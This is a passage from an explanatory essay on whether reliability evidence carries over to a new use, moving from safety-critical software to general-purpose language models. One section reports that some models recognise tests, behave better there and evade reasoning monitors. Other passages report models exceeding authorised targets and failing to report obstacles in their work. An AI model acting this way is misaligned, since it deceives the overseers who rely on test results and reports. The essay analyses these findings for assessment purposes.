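A strict rule also does not stop companies from reusing software. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 gives every safety function a reliability target but lets developers follow recommended methods instead of demonstrating that the software meets it. Later in Ladkin's story of the sensor supplier, a customer needs level 2. The supplier admits that its record is still too short, so the customer goes to a competitor who keeps poorer logs but has followed the prescribed development steps, and the assessor approves the competitor's product. If assessors reject imperfect operating evidence, they may instead rely on a design process whose effect on reliability nobody has measured.

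As a compromise, Ladkin also suggested treating the running software as a *Markov process*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and estimating those probabilities from the operating history. The supplier might then support a level 2 claim without waiting for millions more hours of operation. He left open whether this would work. One difficulty is that a history without failures contains no moves into a failed state, so the most important probabilities would have to come from another source.

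The two camps disagree less than their wording suggests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical profiles as a condition for using the plain formula. Salako and colleagues do not put the hours from the old use into that formula. They add a separate judgement about how the two uses compare, building on earlier work that Littlewood wrote with Salako and Strigini.

### Confidence that the new use is no worse

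The added judgement is a probability that the system is at least as reliable in the new use as in the old one. Even without any further theory, it gives a useful limit. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the system meets its target in the old use, and 90% confident that the new use is no worse. The system can miss the target in the new use only if at least one of these beliefs is false. The probability of that is at most 1% plus 10%, so the assessor can be at least

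$$1 - 0.01 - 0.10 = 0.89$$

or 89% confident about the new use. The true figure may be higher, since the system could be somewhat worse in the new use and still meet the target, but the two beliefs guarantee no more than 89%.

More operation in the old use barely helps. If confidence for the old use rose from 99% to almost 100%, the guaranteed confidence for the new use would rise only to 90%. An assessor who has 99% confidence for the old use and wants 95% for the new one needs to be 96% confident that the new use is no worse. The effort should therefore go into comparing the two uses or testing in the new one.

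The sum treats both figures as the assessor's probabilities given all the evidence, but a 99% confidence bound from a failure-free run is not automatically such a probability.

Salako and colleagues describe several situations that could justify confidence in "no worse":

- **An added safeguard.** If engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, the new system fails only on demands where the old one failed too. Its failure probability is then no higher, whatever the usage profile. (AECL did the reverse when it took hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25.)
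- **Corrected faults.** Removing known faults should improve reliability in the same use, but repairs sometimes introduce new ones. The assessor's confidence should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.
- **A harsher earlier use.** If the old use contained more of the demand classes on which the system fails most often, and the demands within each class are the same, the weighted sum is lower in the new use.

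Rescaling raised the bound by 11% for a system that moved from the second invented plant to the first. In the third situation, the old bound applies unchanged if the engineers also know that the system fails at least as often on pressure losses as on slow temperature rises. The condition on demands within a class rules out the change that destroyed Ariane 5.

Salako and colleagues advise assessors to make prudent use of historical evidence about similar systems when estimating the probability that a system will be no less reliable in its new use. Suppose an assessor starts by assuming that every possible rate of "no worse" outcomes is equally likely, then finds 18 comparable changes of use, none of which made the system less reliable. The probability that the next change will also be no worse is then 19 in 20, or 95%. But each of the 18 counts only if the failure probabilities in both uses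 were known well enough to compare, and for highly reliable systems that knowledge is usually missing.

### The least favourable prior

The 89% guarantee draws on no experience from the new use. Salako and colleagues combine failure-free operation in both uses through *Bayesian inference*, which starts from a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with evidence. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version of the method they state only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the final claim while still agreeing with those beliefs.

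Their example is a driverless car. Before testing, a company is 90% confident that the car will have no more than one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. It wants to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as an average human driver, which they take to mean one fatal accident in 100 million miles. The least favourable prior has 90% of the probability at exactly one fatal accident in 10 billion miles and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. Accident-free miles would rule out a much worse car faster, because such a car would soon have an accident.

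The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After $n$ miles without a fatal accident, they have grown by a factor of $e^{(10^{-8}-10^{-10})n}$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{9.9\times 10^{-9}} \approx 75.5 \text{ million miles}$$

The plain bound would require about 300 million. The difference comes from the company's initial 90% confidence, so it is justified only as far as the evidence supports that figure.

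Now suppose the company has tested the car in City A and wants to use it in City B. It has the same 90% confidence in its goal for each city, and is 95% confident that City B is no worse. The least favourable prior has four parts:

| Share of belief | In City A the car | In City B the car | Effect of clean miles in City A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Meets the goal | Meets the goal | Very little, until the record is enormous |
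| 5% | Just misses the human rate | Just misses the human rate | Becomes steadily less likely |
| 5% | Is almost perfect | Just misses the human rate | None |
| 5% | Is certain to fail at once | Meets the goal | Excluded by the first mile |

With $n_A$ clean miles in City A and $n_B$ in City B, the company reaches 95% confidence about City B when

$$\frac{0.85\,e^{-10^{-10}(n_A+n_B)}}{0.05\,e^{-10^{-8}n_B}+0.05\,e^{-10^{-8}(n_A+n_B)}} \ge 19$$

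The formulas from Salako and colleagues give the following requirements for City B, compared with 75.5 million miles if the company ignores City A altogether:

| Clean miles in City A | Clean miles needed in City B, if 95% confident it is no worse | If only 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million | 87 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
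| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

At 95% confidence, a record of 75.5 million miles in City A reduces the testing needed in City B by about a third. The best possible record, about 460 million miles, reduces it by more than three quarters. With that record and no miles in City B, the company would be 94.1% confident, just below its initial 95% confidence that City B is "no worse".

In this version of the method, old evidence helps only when the doubt about the comparison is smaller than the doubt about the system itself. If the company is 80% confident that City B is no worse than City A, its doubt about the comparison is 20%, which is larger than its 10% doubt about whether the car meets its goal in City B. The least favourable prior can then put the whole 10% on the case where the car is almost perfect in City A and inadequate in City B. No number of clean miles in City A makes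 that case less likely, so the record there does not help. At 95% confidence, only half of the 10% fits that case. The other half has to go on the case where the car is inadequate in both cities, which a clean record in City A does make less likely.

In the bottom row of the table, 10 billion clean miles in City A make the company's task in City B harder than no record would, which looks absurd. A car that only just met its goal would be expected to have one fatal accident over that distance, so the clean record suggests that the car is almost perfect in City A. Under the least favourable prior, a car that is almost perfect in City A is the one that fails in City B.

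Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, because experience would not normally support it. But it is consistent with all the beliefs the company has stated. If the company has evidence against it, such as a reason to think that the same qualities make the car safe in both cities, it can add that as a further belief and repeat the calculation. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing whichever beliefs give the best answer would be unethical and dangerous.

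The method improves on both the strict rule and an informal "sufficiently similar", because the assessor has to put a number on the comparison and can see when it is too low to be useful. The results are only as reliable as that number. For a car moving between two cities with similar roads, 95% might be defensible. It would be much harder to defend for a change like HAKUTO-R's, from a plain to a crater, unless engineers had first checked the design against the new terrain.

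### Other evidence that can carry over

Suppliers sometimes have a long record across several similar products instead of with a single product. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, treat such products as a family. Each product's failure probability is drawn from a family-wide distribution that is not known exactly. They call two products similar if an assessor who had seen neither in operation would have no view about which was more reliable. They found that even excellent records for earlier products raise confidence in a new one only modestly.

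A long operating record gives a precise estimate of one product's reliability, but that product is only one example of its family. Littlewood and Wright note that assessors usually have a lot of data about a few products, but need data about many. The same reasoning applies to one program in several uses, provided the assessor has no reason to expect the next use to be harder. Failure-free operation in ten different plants would then be better evidence about an eleventh than the same number of hours in one plant.

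Another way to depend less on the old profile is to add a second, much simpler system. The Bielefeld chapter presents this idea, from Littlewood and John Rushby, as a practical alternative to relaxing the conditions. Channel A does the full job and is too complex to be free of faults. Channel B can only bring the equipment to a safe state, and is simple enough that engineers can try to prove it correct. Let $P_A$ be the probability that channel A fails dangerously on a demand, $P_B$ the probability that channel B contains any fault at all, and $C$ the probability of a common cause that defeats both. Even if a faulty channel B always fails when channel A does, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

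$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

The chapter sets $P_A$ and $P_B$ at 1 in 1,000 each and $C$ at 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry allows anyone to claim. The result is about 1 in 91,000, far lower than realistic tests of channel A could support on their own.

This arrangement also limits the damage from a change of use. $P_A$ depends on the usage profile, but $P_B$ does not, because a program without faults will not fail under any profile. If a new use made channel A ten times less reliable, the result would change only from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 50,000. The weak point is $C$, which includes mistakes in the requirements, such as the navigation unit's specification leaving out Ariane 5's trajectory.

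## What is known about how general-purpose models are used

Engineers can list the demands on a nuclear protection system because a reactor can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model accepts any text, file or tool result, and its provider does not decide what people will ask of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, now publish statistics on what people ask. They collect these figures mainly to study AI's effect on work and the economy, but the figures are the closest available thing to a usage profile for such models.

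### What counts as a demand

A demand on a model could be one message, one conversation or one finished task. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median conversation in which people write a blog post or article in Claude's chat products takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool in which the model works by itself for long stretches, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give the chat user about thirteen times the weight of the Claude Code user for a similar task. The finished task is usually the better unit for reliability, because users can correct bad drafts along the way and rely only on the result.

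For a model, the input includes the deployer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, any files, and whatever the tools return. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. A model therefore has no sharp failure region. Each input $x$ has its own failure probability $f(x)$, and the probability of failure on demand is the average over the usage profile $P$:

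$$Q = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Conventional software is the special case in which $f(x)$ is always 0 or 1. The bound for clean tests still works, because a test drawn at random from the profile fails with probability $Q$ either way. But testers need to draw a new input for each test, because if they run one prompt a thousand times, they learn $f(x)$ for that prompt and almost nothing about $Q$.

When a model uses tools to search the web or edit files, its own actions determine part of what it reads next, much as steering commands fed back into the flight simulations for Ariane 5. A new version that words its searches differently will find different pages, so its inputs can change even when users make the same requests.

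### The same summary for a student and for a court

Suppose a model summarises 1,000 court judgments (invented figures): 940 summaries are accurate and complete, 50 leave out a minor qualification, and 10 misstate what the court decided. Only the 10 misstatements are failures for a student who wants the gist, but the 50 omissions are also failures for a lawyer who copies a summary into a court filing, because the other side may rely on the missing qualification. The failure probability is therefore 1 in 100 for the student and 6 in 100 for the lawyer, even though the model, inputs and outputs are the same.

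In the weighted sum, the $p_i$ and the demands within each class are unchanged, but the $q_i$ are six times higher. A protection system's specification defines what counts as a failure before installation, whereas for a model's summary this has to be defined for each deployment.

A summary full of unexplained legal terms might be acceptable in a court filing but unsuitable for a student, so the court's standard isn't simply the stricter one. A provider's published score is based on the provider's definition of failure, and a deployer can't convert it to another definition by applying a safety margin. If the deployer had the test outputs, it could regrade them by its own standard without running the model.

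### What the usage studies counted

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the ChatGPT accounts that people manage for themselves. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links companies' ChatGPT Enterprise records to workers' job titles and tasks. Anthropic's June study covers Claude. Automated classifiers sort the conversations in these studies, partly to protect users' privacy.

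| Product | Data | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | A sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted it | Personal accounts, other plans, and software that calls the model directly |
| Claude | Conversations sampled continuously in spring 2026 | Software that reaches Claude through another company's platform |

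Anthropic's classifier found an identifiable product in 93% of Claude conversations. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In the company accounts that Chatterji and colleagues studied, writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common uses, and others included legal work, finance and data analysis. The mix differed by industry, job and seniority, so two companies with the same subscription have different usage profiles.

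These categories are too broad to serve as demand classes. Anthropic points out that an output's type does not show its purpose. Of conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal, and this category includes both travel itineraries and business plans. A model could fail at very different rates on itineraries and business plans, and the consequences of a failure would differ too.

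The units also differ between studies. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers in June 2026. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and an agent working through a long task produces many of them. If an average Codex request produced 20 times as many tokens as a ChatGPT request (an invented ratio), Codex would account for only about 8% of requests. Either figure could be the right weight, depending on whether failures do more harm in longer tasks.

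### How quickly the mix changes

Anthropic's continuous sampling shows that the usage profile changes within a week. Personal use rises from around 35% of Claude's chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people use it less for business letters and slide decks and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. If use is divided only into personal and other, the scale factor for going from weekday tests to weekend use is about 1.4.

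The frequency of a narrower class of requests can change much more. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The scale factor from an average May day to that day is therefore at least 8, so 3,000 clean tests drawn from May's mix would count as no more than 375 for 14 April. The factor does not account for difficulty, and questions asked just before a deadline may also be harder than those asked in May.

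People use a model differently when it gains new abilities. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of individual ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. In Brazil and Colombia the share was above 10%. Someone who had tested the model only on text could not claim a failure probability below 7.8% for the worldwide mix, however many tests it had passed.

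### What the figures leave out

OpenAI warns that its individual data probably underrepresents business and technical use. Software that calls a model directly is a larger gap, because much of what a deployer builds works this way, such as a claims-handling system or a customer helpline. Anthropic includes these calls only when they come directly to its servers. Nobody has comparable figures for openly downloadable models, because users run them on their own machines and no provider receives the requests.

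Researchers outside AI companies mostly have to rely on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage data. The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and tested them on WildChat, one of these public collections. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The groups had tested their questions under one usage profile and applied them under another. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the private conversations to check the results.

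The most important missing number for estimating risk is the share of demands where a mistake would do serious harm. One of the three groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, came closest to measuring it. The lab found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. But it counted a task as consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo. That would include a routine email to a colleague as well as a court filing, so the share of demands where a mistake would do serious harm is probably much lower.

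Frequency of use is a poor substitute for this number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis made up about a third of the sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. A test set that copied the observed mix would have the most tests for the most common work, regardless of how serious a mistake there would be.

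### What providers and deployers can see

A provider and a deployer each hold part of the information that a reliability estimate needs:

| Information | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask | Requests from many customers, if they reach its servers | Its own users' requests only |
| What the output is for | Has to infer it from the text | Knows, or can ask |
| Whether the output was wrong, and what that cost | Seldom learns of it unless someone complains | Can compare it with corrections, complaints and later events |
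| What changed between versions | Knows the training and the full test results | Has the version name and the published summary |

Contracts limit what providers can learn about how their models are used less than customers might expect. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data, but Chatterji and colleagues show that it can still analyse those customers' use in aggregate.

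Providers have plenty of demands but lack knowledge of the outcomes. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and one request from each would be an enormous sample. But if people notice only a fraction $c$ of failures, $N$ demands that appear clean count as only $cN$ checked ones. If users reported 1 in 10,000 failures, a billion requests without a report would support no stronger claim than 100,000 checked tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, includes a test for false statements in cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful but leave out the false statements that users believed.

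Providers also choose many tests for their difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the safety tests for GPT-6 Astra use challenging requests taken from real traffic. This is a sensible way to learn about the $q_i$ of difficult classes, which would appear too rarely in a random sample. The overall score on such a set is not the failure probability of any deployment, because no deployment receives that mix of requests.

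### Versions, instructions and habits

A claim that software is proven in use needs a fixed program and a matching usage profile. Models change too often to meet the first condition for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, on 17 November. Between those releases it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an update to two other models; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra; and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences.

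A new version of a model can behave far better than an older one. In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they were authorised to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its normal safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A longer track record would be a poor reason for a deployer to keep the older model.

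But improvement in one class does not guarantee improvement in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A deployer who relied on the model to report such problems could find the newer version less reliable, even though its results on most of OpenAI's alignment tests were about the same.

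OpenAI found that instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so a company that calls the same model from its own software without those instructions should expect a different failure rate. For reliability purposes, the instructions and tools are both part of the program. In a typical week, 21% of active users at OpenAI's heaviest-using enterprise customers use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and software, compared with 9% at typical enterprise customers.

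Fine-tuning, in which deployers train a model further on their own examples, changes the program more deeply. In the NASA projects, developers could identify the modules that nobody had changed, and those had very few faults. Deployers have no such assurance with a fine-tuned model, because the extra training can change its behaviour even on requests unlike any of the examples.

Anthropic's March 2026 study, as PPC Land reported, found that people who had used Claude for six months or longer had successful conversations more often than newer users. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for task type, model, country and use case. This looks like a within-class change, in which the same kind of request becomes easier for the model because a practised user words it better. Another explanation is that people who get poor results stop using Claude. The measure of success, introduced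 in the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), is also indirect, because Claude itself judges success by answering a set question about each transcript.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Since February 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's enterprise customers has grown 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering. Legal departments presumably had few users to begin with, so this growth exaggerates their present share. But a failure rate measured among the engineers who used Codex in February is weak evidence of how often it fails at the legal work added since.

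### Models that recognise a test

Given the same signals, Ariane's navigation unit would have behaved the same on a test bench as in flight, but a model may behave differently if something in the input reveals that it is being tested. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model, in the reasoning it writes before an answer, considers how it will be graded or rewarded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes this finding and another, that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings weaken test evidence, because a model that recognizes a test can fail less often there than in use, and one that evades monitors can hide some of the failures that do occur.

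The effect of recognition is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of the tests in some class and never fails on those, while on the rest it fails with the same probability $q$ as in real use. Testers then see failures at a rate of $(1-r)q$, and the bound becomes

$$q \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{(1-r)N}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests ($r$ = 90%), then 3,000 clean tests support a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the tests support no claim. Testers cannot measure $r$ directly, because a model may recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning.

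This is close to the worst case. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The concern is greater for conduct, such as staying within authorised limits, than for ability, because a model that misreads a contract will not read it correctly when the contract is part of a test. But conduct matters a great deal when companies let agents act on their systems. After publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

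One remedy is to build tests from real work, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment on the company's internal Codex traffic. But OpenAI's staff are unusual users, with about 95% using plugins every week, roughly ten times the share at a typical enterprise customer. A forecast that is accurate for OpenAI may still need rescaling for other organisations.

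### How far Ariane is a guide

There are good reasons to doubt that a learned model will fail the way Ariane's software did. The navigation unit shut down because one number did not fit its format. A model's answer depends on billions of numbers set by training on very broad material, and an unfamiliar request seldom makes it stop. The navigation unit also could not learn, whereas Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets reasoning tests for AI, credited GPT-6 Astra with a "meaningful step change" in navigating and solving novel environments, and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

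The formula for untested classes also fits poorly if analysts treat every new wording as a separate class. Many requests are new in their exact wording, and models handle most of them well. Success on many unrelated tasks is some reason to expect success on another. An assessor could reasonably start with more confidence in a "no worse" claim about a new use of such a model than in the same claim about a program written for one rocket.

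It is difficult to say how much more, because nobody knows how far the benefit of broad training extends. Engineers can group pressure losses by steepness because they understand the physics and can read the code. They have no comparable way to tell which requests are equally difficult for a model, and a request that looks routine to a person may not be routine for the model. A model's failures are also less conspicuous than a rocket's. A summary that misstates a judgment can read as fluently as a correct one, so people may notice only a small fraction of failures.

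The Therac-25 may be the closer comparison. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations that the Stanford lab studied, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. This gave them a chance to catch mistakes before any harm was done, as the Therac-20's interlocks did. People leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code than in chat, and Anthropic found that this is true even when both products use the same model. A company that moves a model from supervised chat to unattended work may change neither the model nor the tasks, but the model's good record was partly due to the people checking its output.

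## Experiments on whether test results carry over to a new use

People who check a model's output can catch its mistakes, but people can also lose its good answers. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised study of this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios that doctors had written, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the same ten scenarios:

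| Task | Model given the full case | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

Models given the whole case failed to identify a condition about 5% of the time, while members of the public using the models failed over 65% of the time and did no better than the control group. Conversation logs showed that users left out important symptoms, and that models named relevant conditions that users then omitted from their final answers.

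The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are actually ill might give more detail or less. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of medical questions, and all three models date from 2024. But these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

### Doctors with a model's advice

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians, who know which symptoms matter. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second (2025), on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In the third, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with a model did not clearly beat the model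 alone in either of the later trials.

A model's score is therefore a poor estimate of what a doctor will achieve with it, even when the model helps. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The study compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave first without help and then with a model's advice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may come from looking at each question twice. Physicians adopted the model's correct advice 64% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice 65% of the time when their first answer was right.

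Citations changed both figures. When physicians judged that a citation supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Let $c$ be the proportion of disagreements in which the model is right, counting only those where one of them is. The physician's final answer is then correct with probability

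$$0.34c + 0.92(1-c) \quad\text{without a supporting citation}$$

$$0.77c + 0.35(1-c) \quad\text{with one}$$

The physician is equally accurate with and without citations when $c$, the share of disagreements in which the model is right, is 57%. If $c$ is 90%, citations raise the physician's accuracy on those questions from 40% to 73%. If it is only 30%, they lower it from 75% to 48%. The calculation assumes that citations caused the difference, which is uncertain because cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways. If they did cause it, a hospital could find such a tool useful when testing it on routine cases, but harmful in a clinic for unusual ones.

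### The same task in one message or several

The conversations in Bean's study differed from the direct tests in many ways at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated one difference, whether the model gets all the information at the start. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests across several messages. In a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, for example, the first message asked when he would be ready, and later messages gave his speed, his target and the rate of melting.

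Each of 15 models received the instructions in three forms: the original text, all the pieces together as a bulleted list, and one piece at a time in a conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in all. These are the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
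|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were split across a conversation. Models given the split instructions as a list kept about 95% of their original score, so information lost in the splitting does not explain the drop.

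o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the other models. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even when new information contradicted it. Splitting the instruction into just two parts caused the problem in both models they tested this way.

### Lower ability or more variable results

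A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it now does the same task well on one run and badly on the next. Laban and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. They called the 90th percentile of the scores *aptitude*, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles *unreliability*. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% from the original instructions to the conversations. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

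An invented example shows what the two measures pick up. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its runs, and each run scores either 0 or 100:

| Pattern of success | Aptitude | Unreliability | Failures on one attempt | Failures after two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60% of instructions, never on the others | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Succeeds on 6 runs in 10 of every instruction | 100 | 100 | 40% | 16% |

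The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can tell which answer is right. The results were much closer to the second pattern, so a user who isn't making progress has good reason to start again in a new conversation. For someone who makes one attempt and relies on the answer, the probability of failure on demand is 40% under either pattern.

Four of the six tasks were scored simply as right or wrong. On those, a model could drop from ten successes in ten attempts to six without any loss of aptitude, and the whole decline would appear as unreliability. The 16% figure therefore understates how much success rates fell.

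Lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, often makes its answers more consistent. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions dropped from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In conversations, it dropped only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not improve at all. Unreliability stayed around 30 points even when the researchers also set the simulated user's temperature to its lowest value. Repeating everything the user had said so far at every turn helped a little more, raising GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the original instructions.

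The main weakness of the experiment is the simulated user. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients and found that these did not predict how real people would fare. Laban and colleagues think their simulation favored the models, because every conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information. Each conversation also stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could try several times. On the other hand, few real users reveal one fact per message. The 39% drop is good evidence that models handle incomplete requests worse, but it is not an estimate of how much worse they do with any particular group of users.

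Two papers from 2026 discuss this result. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure comes from a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than from a lack of ability. The models' good scores on the bulleted lists support this. But users still get the wrong answer, so the explanation matters for fixing the problem and has very little bearing on how often it occurs.

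Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, show that training can largely close the gap between a model's performance when it gets a task in a single message and when it gets the task in pieces over a conversation. A model that sees the complete task teaches a copy of itself that sees it in pieces. In conversations, small models from four families then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues also state that even frontier models still had the gap in May 2026. That was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the paper doesn't establish whether the newest models have it.

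### One model, two scores

Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing how people use it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of a poor result from GPT-5.6 Sol.

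The organisers' software, or *harness*, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises the record when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

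ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now reports results from both kinds of setup. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and its provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
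|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a difference of up to 45 points with the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter, so an engineer who tuned it in one setup would learn little about the other.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, the first perfect score on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% (Mowshowitz gives 79%). Claude Fable 5.2's highest score on the ARC Prize list is 97.72%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's. The gap between the highest listed score and the standard-harness score was larger still for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

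GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% required both the newer model and the better setup, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes it to the setup alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the leaderboard with the organisers' harness of the time, so if that harness was comparable to the later one, about 55 of the 92 points gained came without the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it similar memory features.

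OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as its own products. This is sensible for people who use those products, though OpenAI also has an interest in the higher score. A company that builds its own software and sends the model only the latest few messages should expect a score closer to the standard result. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it compares all models under the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with those conditions.

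### A hospital model away from home

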